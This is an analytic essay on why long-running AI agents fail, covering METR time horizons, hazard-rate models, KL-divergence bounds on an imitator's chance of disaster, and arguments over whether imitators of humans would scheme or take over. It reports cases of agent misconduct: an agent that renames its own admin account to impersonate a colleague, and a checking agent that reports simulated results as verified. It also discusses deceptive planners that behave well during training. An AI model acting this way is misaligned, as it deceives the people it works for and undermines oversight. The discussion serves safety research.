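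The largest body of data for testing the model comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, using estimates for tasks without reliable records. An agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

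A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also doesn't treat a long string of separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. METR published its latest evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,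 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment.

The human times also add uncertainty. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

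### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the independent-error model to METR's earlier data. He replaced steps with minutes of human time and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length h, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and h is the 50% horizon:

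chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

For a 90 percent chance of success, the task length t must be h × ln(0.9)/ln(0.5), or about 0.15h. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would therefore succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about six hours. For 99 percent, the length drops to about h/70, or 35 minutes for this agent. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to finish two. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

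Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error. He compared the curves by eye and left formal tests to others. The fit suggested to him that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

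People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted *Weibull curves*, which add a number k that describes how the hazard rate changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work, given success so far. It falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40 percent of what it was after one hour.

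The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at high success rates. The table gives the task lengths that an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete at higher success rates. The last column uses METR's type of curve, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is in the middle of the range that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported for the models tested.

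| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds | 47 seconds |

Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, because neither of the last two curves fits the data better than the other. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that its curve can't fit the results for hard and easy tasks separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks may appear to get worse at easy ones.

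### Falling hazard, or a mixture of tasks

The hazard rate measured across tasks could fall over time because an agent that survives the first hours is less likely to fail in later ones, which would favor long runs. It would also fall if each task had a constant hazard rate but some tasks were harder per hour than others.

Suppose half the tasks of every length have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 1. Average success is 64 percent on one-hour tasks, 48 percent on two-hour tasks and 18 percent on ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant rate, 64 percent success at one hour would mean only 40 percent at two hours and 1 percent at ten. The mixture does better on long tasks because the successes come almost entirely from the easier half, even though the hazard rate never falls during any task.

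Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that even a perfectly measured curve of the Weibull or METR type cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at length t is exactly as likely as succeeding once at length 2t, and this remains true after averaging over tasks. In the mixture above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 48 percent of the time, the same as a single run of a two-hour task.

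If the hazard rises within a task, an agent's chance of completing two tasks of length t equals its chance of completing one task of some length shorter than 2t. Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs. For the typical leading model, the matching length was about 1.3t in METR's older data set and 1.4t in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard.

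The test's evidence against a constant hazard is stronger in some data than in others. Runs that METR launched together might succeed or fail together for technical reasons, so Zhao repeated the test with pairs from different batches. The 95 percent interval then excluded a constant or falling average hazard for all five leading models in the older data, and for three of the five he could test in the newer data. When he used only tasks with measured human times, the newer data no longer excluded a constant hazard for any of the ten leading models. The test also assumes that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones.

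Even a solid result could mean either that errors compound, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on, or that longer tasks more often contain something the agent can't do at all. METR's description of GPT-5 supports the second explanation for at least some tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if outcomes were independent.

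The time a task takes a human is also a poor substitute for its number of steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the difficulty for AI vary freely with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, which a constant chance of failure per human minute can't explain. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

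To separate the effect of compounding errors from that of harder content, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole. Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task, keeping a running total, and found that models without written reasoning made errors more often as they went on. METR's tasks each come in only one length, so they don't allow this comparison.

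### Runs that derail

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context window.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, summarizes the results. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The trouble began with errors such as misreading delivery schedules and forgetting orders. Derailment had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain it well. These results describe models from early 2025, and newer ones may derail less often.

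Chen, Wang and Qu treat independent errors as a useful null model, and they read the contrast between good and ruined runs as evidence against it. The contrast alone is weak evidence, because a small, constant chance of permanent breakdown would also ruin a few runs and leave most intact. Decay would look smooth only in the average over many runs. The results do count against the idea that losses come from thousands of small, unrelated slips. If each run had around 10,000 such slips, the number would typically differ by about 1 percent from run to run, and all of a model's runs would end with similar profits. The large differences between runs imply that a few events, or one repeated mistake, decide the outcome.

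The survey also describes a danger of long runs. When a run outgrows the context window, the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. A summary written to preserve what the task requires can omit a safety rule from the start of the run because the rule hasn't come up since. In the office, a summary made on Wednesday could leave out the clerk's instruction never to delete the archive, and even an assistant that had followed every instruction in its context would no longer have that one.

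### Where errors enter and whether agents repair them

In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how little one can learn from a step count. The agent took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

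Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, a language model read the full record and identified the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. Of these errors, 42 percent were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26 percent were invented facts or results.

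In 68 of the 95 runs, something the agents saw or wrote before the end contradicted the error. They acted on this evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually retried or made a new plan, which changed the next action but not the false belief underlying it. None of the 34 responses fully removed the error.

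This last figure is limited evidence about repair, because the sample contains only failed runs and the method selects an error that led to the failure. That excludes any error that agents repaired completely and any run that they rescued. Wang and colleagues did find repairs. In 11 runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than the language model did, and in most of these the agents had later corrected that earlier mistake. Measuring the rate of repair would require a sample that includes successful runs.

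Selection also exaggerates how early errors occur. If a run contains three or four fatal errors at random times, the earliest typically falls about a fifth of the way through, even though errors are no more common at the start. The annotators recorded a second, unrelated fatal error in about a third of the runs. Many runs were also short, with a median of nine or ten steps in the larger group, so 18 percent of the way through is often the second step.

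A larger study of coding agents reached a similar result. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,843 runs by seven leading models working in a text terminal and annotated 1,794 of them by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. Most came from factual errors, such as a false assumption about the task or the system. Errors of this kind persist into later steps.

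*Strained Coherence* (2026) describes coding agents that acknowledge a conflict in their reasoning and then take an action that doesn't resolve it. A language model that searched the records for such moments could predict which runs would fail, although the study doesn't claim that the model identifies the pattern correctly in each case. If a visible sign at one step predicts later failure, the chance of failure depends on what happened earlier in the run, contrary to the independent-error model.

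*Coherence Collapse* (2026) classified 914 failures of one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems used in the correction experiments. Coherence collapsed in 64 percent of the longest quarter of runs, compared with 22 percent of the shortest quarter. Length may be an effect of the collapse rather than its cause, because an agent that has lost coherence keeps trying things. One subtype, in which the agent spoiled nearly correct code, made up 10 to 11 percent of failures at every length.

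Some evidence suggests that better models are better at repairing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined roughly 30 failed runs from each of two models, an early GPT-4 model and a newer one. They found that the newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The sample was small and included only failures. Experiments that insert errors measure repair more cleanly. In one, a model recovered from nearly three quarters of the errors planted in its reasoning.

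### A million steps with a check at each one

Checking each step before the next begins can keep small errors from adding up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution for 20 disks without an error.

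A separate call to the model chose each move. Its prompt contained the rules, the strategy and the current position, but not the history, so reading earlier mistakes couldn't lead the model to make new ones. The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was a fixed number of votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

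Suppose each call is right with probability 0.998, errors are independent, and an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes. The chance of accepting a wrong move is then (0.002/0.998)³, or about eight in a billion. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is 99 percent, compared with about 10^(−912) without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs would need only slightly more calls per step.

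This result shows that a per-step error rate doesn't necessarily make very long runs impossible, but it depends on conditions that the clerk's office lacks. Every move in the puzzle has one right answer, the position contains everything the next call needs, and the strategy is known in advance. Voting removes random slips, but if most calls share a misunderstanding, the wrong answer wins the vote. Wang and colleagues' agents mostly went wrong through faulty decisions and beliefs, which voting may not correct.

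Wang and colleagues' judgments about possible remedies support the same conclusion. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so agents restarted from that point would have repeated the error. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with such a judge, so this is an estimate of what it could have seen, and a real judge might have missed the evidence too.

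### Failures, departures and disasters

A failed task in these records is not the same as a departure from a demonstrator's choices, which is what the theorems count. Most of these agents are not pure imitators, and the records include no demonstrator to compare them with step by step. METR's human times show how long people took, but not what they would have done in the situations the agent reached. People also fail many of the tasks, so an agent could work differently from any human in every run and still succeed more often than people do.

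The records contain even less information about disasters. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and a failed attempt does no lasting damage outside the test. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent never touched a system that anyone else used. An agent in such a setting can't delete a real archive, so the absence of deletions is no evidence that it wouldn't delete one if it could. METR's newer data set also contains only about 24,000 runs, so an event that happens once in a million runs would probably not appear in it even if the tasks made it possible.

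## The chance of a disastrous trajectory in a run of millions of steps

These records can't be used to measure how often an agent causes a very rare disaster, so anyone who needs that rate has to derive it. With the theorems, the derivation can start from the distance between the imitator's policy and the demonstrator's.

Let B be the set of trajectories that contain a disaster, such as the loss of the archive. A run is either in B or not, regardless of its length or how early the disaster happens, so the linear bound Tε applies instead of the quadratic one. This bound is useless for runs long enough that Tε exceeds 1. KL divergence gives different bounds, which depend heavily on its direction.

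### How much risk a given KL allows

As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, we can sort all trajectories into two groups, here with and without a disaster. The KL between the two policies on this single question is at most κ, the KL for the whole run. Write y for the demonstrator's chance of disaster, P(B), and x for the imitator's, Q(B). For forward KL,

y·ln(y/x) + (1 − y)·ln[(1 − y)/(1 − x)] ≤ κ

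If the clerk never causes a disaster, y is 0 and this becomes

x ≤ 1 − e^(−κ)

By the chain rule, a forward KL of 10⁻⁶ at each of a million steps adds up to 1. The assistant's chance of disaster could then be as high as 63 percent.

An assistant can reach this limit. Suppose it copies the clerk exactly, except that at each step it has about a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the archive. It gives her action a probability of e^(−0.000001), so the KL is 10⁻⁶ per step. The chance that it gets through a million steps without deleting the archive is e^(−1), or 37 percent. No proof can therefore lower the limit without further assumptions about the assistant.

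Reverse KL puts much more weight on actions the demonstrator avoids. The same grouping gives

x·ln(x/y) + (1 − x)·ln[(1 − x)/(1 − y)] ≤ κ

The terms x·ln x and (1 − x)·ln(1 − x) add up to at least −ln 2, which they reach at x = ½. The term −(1 − x)·ln(1 − y) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is x·ln(1/y) − ln 2 ≤ κ, or

Q(B) ≤ (κ + ln 2) / ln(1/P(B))

If the clerk would lose the archive in one run out of a billion, ln(1/P(B)) is 20.7. With κ = 1, the assistant's chance is at most about 8 percent. With κ = 100, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all. Solving the original inequality numerically gives somewhat lower limits:

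| KL per step | KL over a million steps | Forward KL, demonstrator never causes a disaster | Reverse KL, demonstrator's chance is 10⁻⁹: formula | Same, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 99.995% | 52% | 52% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | almost 100% | no limit | no limit |

The last row gives no limit because even a small reverse KL can allow a rare event to become certain. Suppose the assistant draws its runs from the clerk's, but only from those in which she loses the archive. It then loses the archive every time, yet its reverse KL is only ln(1/P(B)), or 20.7. Over a million steps, that is about 0.00002 per step. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* reports that its software agents had a reverse KL of about 0.1 per token from their teacher, which would add up to 20.7 in roughly 200 tokens.

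If the clerk's chance of causing the disaster is exactly zero, any finite reverse KL means the model's chance is also zero. But a language model ordinarily gives every token some positive probability, so its reverse KL to a person who never deletes anything is infinite unless the engineers block the action.

### Three assistants with the same average

A small average KL per step can describe very different assistants. Suppose the clerk never deletes the archive and begins each of a million letters with "Dear" or "Hello" at random, and compare three imitators:

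| How the assistant differs from her | Average forward KL per step | Total | Chance of deleting the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Dear" 50.07 percent of the time instead of 50 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| Has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the archive at every step | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% |
| Has a 63 percent chance of deleting it when the disk first fills up, and is otherwise perfect | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% |

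In the last row, we assume that the disk fills up once in every run. Testing would not reliably reveal the difference either. The second assistant deletes the archive in about 10 percent of 100,000-step trials, and the third never deletes it during a trial if the disk fills up only after the trial ends.

An engineer could spot the third assistant by checking the log loss at each step, because the loss would jump to 1 at just one of them. This works only if the engineer has a recording in which the disk fills up and the demonstrator's choices are predictable at that moment. If they weren't predictable, the engineer wouldn't know what log loss to expect from a perfect copy.

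### One run in a million, and a million copies

To keep the added chance of disaster below one in a million over a million steps, the chance per step has to average less than 10⁻¹². Testing alone can hardly establish this, because engineers would need to observe about three million complete runs without a disaster to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance per run is below one in a million. At one action every six seconds, a single assistant would take about 570,000 years to complete those runs.

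If a million offices each use a copy for one such run in parallel, the expected number of disasters is one. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. Lowering that to one in a million across all the offices would require a chance of disaster of 10⁻¹⁸ per step. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure with a probability of one in a billion could still happen many times if a billion people ran agents continuously.

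Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they share the same parameters. An unusual message or a software update that makes one fail may make them all fail. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that every copy deletes its archive on the same day, and otherwise none does. With a million copies, the expected number of disasters is still one. Failing together is better than failing independently if even one disaster is unacceptable, but much worse if society can cope with one lost archive but not a million at once.

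Yang and colleagues also propose a way to measure such small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur. They adjust the model's parameters so that the event becomes common, generate text with the altered model, and weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted samples give the event's probability under the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 10⁻⁷ that depended on the presence of particular tokens, each estimate for the smaller model needed only 128 samples once the altered version had been trained. In 95 percent of repeated trials, these estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events.

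Small errors accumulate in this method too. Each sample's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so slight differences between the two models can make the weights of long runs vary enormously. If the altered model rarely produces one of the ways the disaster can happen, the estimate will usually be too low. Each estimate also applies to one fixed input, but an office assistant keeps receiving new mail.

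### An illustration with drift and return

The KL limits don't describe how a disaster develops during a run. We can model the assistant as always being in one of two conditions, normal or drifted. A drifted assistant may be working from a false belief, reading a history full of its own mistakes, or pursuing a changed goal. Chen, Wang and Qu treat a changed goal as a separate kind of failure from getting individual actions wrong.

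The following numbers are invented. At each step, a normal assistant drifts with probability 10⁻⁴ and a drifted one returns to normal with probability 10⁻². The chance of disaster at each step is 10⁻¹⁰ when the assistant is normal and 10⁻⁶ when it has drifted.

If the assistant never drifted, its chance of disaster over a million steps would be about 0.01 percent. If it drifts but can return, it drifts about 100 times and stays drifted for about 100 steps each time. Each of those 10,000 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the chance over the whole run is about 1 percent. If it can't return, it typically drifts after about 10,000 steps and stays that way for the rest of the run, which raises the chance to 63 percent.

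| Chance of returning, per step | Average length of a drift | Chance of disaster in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10 steps | 0.1% |
| 10⁻² | 100 steps | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 steps | 9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 steps | 39% |
| 0 | rest of the run | 63% |

Halving the chance of drift roughly halves the risk if the assistant returns quickly, but makes almost no difference if it never returns. An assistant that drifts after 20,000 steps instead of 10,000 still has 98 percent of the run left.

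If a run that drifts never returns, the chance of disaster at first grows almost with the square of the run's length. It is about 0.005 percent after 1,000 steps and 0.019 percent after 2,000, because a longer run has more time both to drift and to do harm afterwards. This is consistent with the linear bound, which allows 10 percent after 1,000 steps if every drift begins with a departure from what the clerk would do and nothing else goes wrong.

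Wang and colleagues use a similar model in which an agent's state is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their example, also invented, an error occurs with probability 0.03 per step and a contaminated agent fails with probability 0.05 per step. Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 0.25 per step increases survival over 100 steps from about 10 to about 60 percent.

Some measurements suggest that real agents have something like a drifted condition. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a software agent's next step is wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures are 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Part of the increase may arise because harder tasks produce more wrong steps, whether the previous step was correct or wrong.

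If each error had a 40.4 percent chance of being followed by another, a streak of wrong steps would last fewer than two steps on average. Yet in 69.5 percent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never recovered. A correct next step is therefore poor evidence of recovery, because the agent can take it while still relying on a false belief. These figures include wrong steps of every kind, and they don't show whether drift makes a destructive action 10,000 times more likely, as assumed in the illustration.

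### Would an imitator of humans do what no human has done?

Estimates like these depend on numbers nobody has. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, try to do without them, at least for human extinction, the worst disaster. They argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human, which a sufficiently advanced imitator should not be.

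P(B) is practically zero, and Q(B) is close to it for a good imitator. But an assistant that caused a disaster in one run out of 1,000 would still be an excellent imitator by most standards, since its other 999 runs could be perfect. By this argument, disaster is improbable for a good imitator, but guaranteeing a probability of at most about one in a million would require a total distance of about one in a million.

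After Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew disputed its main premise. He argued that no human has taken control of the world because nobody has been able to, so that history is no evidence of what people would do if they suddenly had the ability, or of what their imitator would do. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them powerful enough to take control.

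Another participant replied that few people want that much power. They argued that someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks for $10 trillion, and that people usually gain power gradually. A good imitator would behave the same way, they said, and the presence of many imitators would make it hard for any one to take control. Matthew thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if the share were below 10 percent. Both were confident that most people wouldn't want extinction.

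This dispute is about covariate shift. Situations in which one person could control the world have almost no probability under P, so the imitator's behavior there adds almost nothing to the forward KL. An imitator with extremely low log loss could therefore still behave very differently in such a situation.

How an imitator behaves there depends on how it generalizes. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested in 2019 that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler rule from cases where people acted well, then pursue X in ways no person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that even very careful human work looks nothing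 like a plan that begins with taking over the world to ensure success.

They give a similar answer to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own text as the story of an AI that seizes power. The model would be imitating the human author of such a story, who can describe a takeover in general terms but doesn't know how to carry one out, so the imitated text wouldn't contain a working plan.

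Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but reply that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. For instance, an imitator might work out how a person would order a computer by email without sending the email. For an assistant with access to a mailbox, this reply holds only if the assistant takes only the actions it predicts the person would take.

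### Mistakes at important moments

More generally, training on an average is less reliable when a few decisions matter far more than the rest. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such situations, engineers can keep collecting data and retraining. The system does badly for a while when circumstances change, but its bad decisions do little harm in total.

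He makes this precise with two quantities. The most that one decision can cost, if the system acts well from then on, is ρ, which resembles the recoverability measure u in the theorem about DAgger. The number of decisions the system makes before the engineers can retrain it is k. The aim is to lose no more than a constant times

ρ · k · √T

relative to a system that always acts as intended. Suppose each of a million decisions can waste at most a minute, and retraining takes ten decisions. Leaving out the constant, the loss is at most 10,000 minutes, or 0.6 seconds per decision. If a single decision can destroy a million minutes of work, the limit rises to ten billion minutes, which is far more than there is to lose.

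The guarantee also assumes that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources before the engineers correct it. Even when stakes are low, things could get worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. But Christiano treats catastrophes as the other half of the problem, which average performance doesn't solve.

The third assistant in the table above makes its one mistake by accident. Critics of imitation also worry that something inside the learned model could deliberately choose when to make a mistake. In 2016, Christiano described an imitator that considers many possible explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings produce the data to influence our world. Such an explanation would predict human behavior perfectly until a moment those beings had chosen, then predict something harmful. He considered this possible but not likely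 in real systems.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator should prefer a simpler explanation. The beings would have to choose our world from a range of important worlds that they could exploit. A model that draws a world directly from the same range explains the data equally well and is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

In a 2019 paper mainly about reinforcement learning, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a related possibility. A learned system might contain a planner with its own goal, which behaves well during training to avoid being changed and pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why imitation training would probably not produce such a planner. First, nothing in training would lead the planner to consider a world that lasts beyond the next update to its parameters. Second, to imitate people well, the network must already contain a part that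 computes what a person would do. During training, the planner would only approve that part's answers, and a constant "yes" could replace it, so training should tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful.

They don't consider the second reason conclusive, partly because the two parts might share parameters. Log loss can't settle the question either, because a network that would fail only at a moment absent from the recordings can have exactly the same loss on them as a network that would never fail. The disagreement is about which of these two networks training is more likely to produce.

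### What an optimizer can do with a small probability

When developers continue training an imitator with reinforcement learning, they may penalize the agent's reverse KL from the original imitator, known as the *base policy*, to keep the agent from becoming too strange. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Hutter also co-wrote this paper, and it is consistent with the other one because it covers systems that maximize a reward while staying close to an imitator, rather than systems that only imitate.

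The first difficulty is that closeness in KL isn't transitive. The imitator described earlier, which deletes the archive one time in a hundred, has a forward KL of only 0.01 from a clerk who never deletes it. An optimized assistant that behaves exactly like this imitator has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite reverse KL from the clerk.

A careful imitator can't avoid giving some probability to things its demonstrator would never do. Suppose the imitator uses Bayes' rule on a list of all computable models of the clerk, giving more weight to shorter programs. Take an event that has never happened in the office, such as the arrival of a message in Icelandic. For every model on the list, another makes the same predictions until that event and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. Earlier recordings can't be used to distinguish the two. The second program is longer because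 it has to describe the event, the reward and a method of planning. If this takes Δ extra bits, its weight is lower by a factor of about 2^Δ.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that after such an event, an optimizer can follow a nearly reward-maximizing plan for the rest of its run with a total KL divergence of about Δ·ln 2. This amount doesn't depend on the length of the run or on how safe the clerk is. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extremely slowly.

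If Δ were 100, an imitator acting alone would follow the strange plan with probability around 10⁻³⁰. An optimizer could follow it every time with a total KL of 69, or about 0.00007 per step over a million steps. A tiny probability is therefore much more dangerous when an optimizer is searching for high reward than when the plan can only occur by chance.

The theorem describes an idealized learner, so the paper also reports an experiment. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The trained agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and was rewarded for how positive a student's replies sounded. Its total KL divergence from the base policy couldn't exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which gave a reliable score of 0.5 per reply. Most of the KL divergence came at the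 start, because once the teacher had been silent a few times, the base policy gave further silence a higher probability. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently.

A KL of 10 is roughly enough to make certain something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think that repeated silence is even rarer among real teachers. In 89 percent of comparisons, a language model used as a judge rated the base policy's conversations better than those of the agent with a KL budget of 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent with the smaller budget was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the agent with the larger budget was silent more often, although the KL per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

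The experiment confirms that an optimizer can turn a predictive model toward a simple behavior with only a small penalty, but that behavior was a teacher's silence, which is far from catastrophic. The theorem also requires dangerous plans to be simple enough to incur only a small penalty, which the experiment doesn't confirm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the full effect, but they think it should become a greater concern with more careful and open-minded learners.

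Replacing KL with total variation would make the problem worse. If an optimizer is allowed to differ from a perfect copy of the clerk by a total variation distance of 0.01, it can shift 0.01 of probability to the action with the highest reward, even if she never takes that action.

They propose measuring the KL from the ask-for-help imitator of Cohen and colleagues instead. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the true model stays plausible. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is therefore within the same KL of the demonstrator, and it never takes an action that she would never take. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model, and staying close to human behavior may limit how far the system can surpass people.

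### Resets, checkpoints and shorter runs

If drift accumulates, engineers can interrupt it. In the illustration without return, suppose they restart the assistant in its normal condition at regular intervals and let it work for a million steps in total:

| Restart after every | Chance of disaster over a million steps |
|---|---|
| never | 63% |
| 10,000 steps | 31% |
| 1,000 steps | 5% |
| 100 steps | 0.5% |

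No restart schedule can bring the chance of disaster below 0.01 percent, because a disaster can happen even in the normal condition. Restarts also make no difference for the assistant with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the archive at every step. Over a million steps, it has a 63 percent chance of deleting the archive, whether those steps form one run or 1,000.

A restart works only if it removes the drift. Clearing the assistant's context removes the false information stored there, but not a faulty habit in its parameters or a wrong balance in the ledger. The new run reads the same ledger and can go wrong in the same way. Notes from the previous run can also pass on a mistake, but if the engineers discard them, the assistant may lose the record of an instruction or a promise to a customer.

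Runs can be shortened only if the work divides into pieces and someone or something can check each piece. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. They also cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error. When a person approves a faulty piece, the drift continues into the next run.

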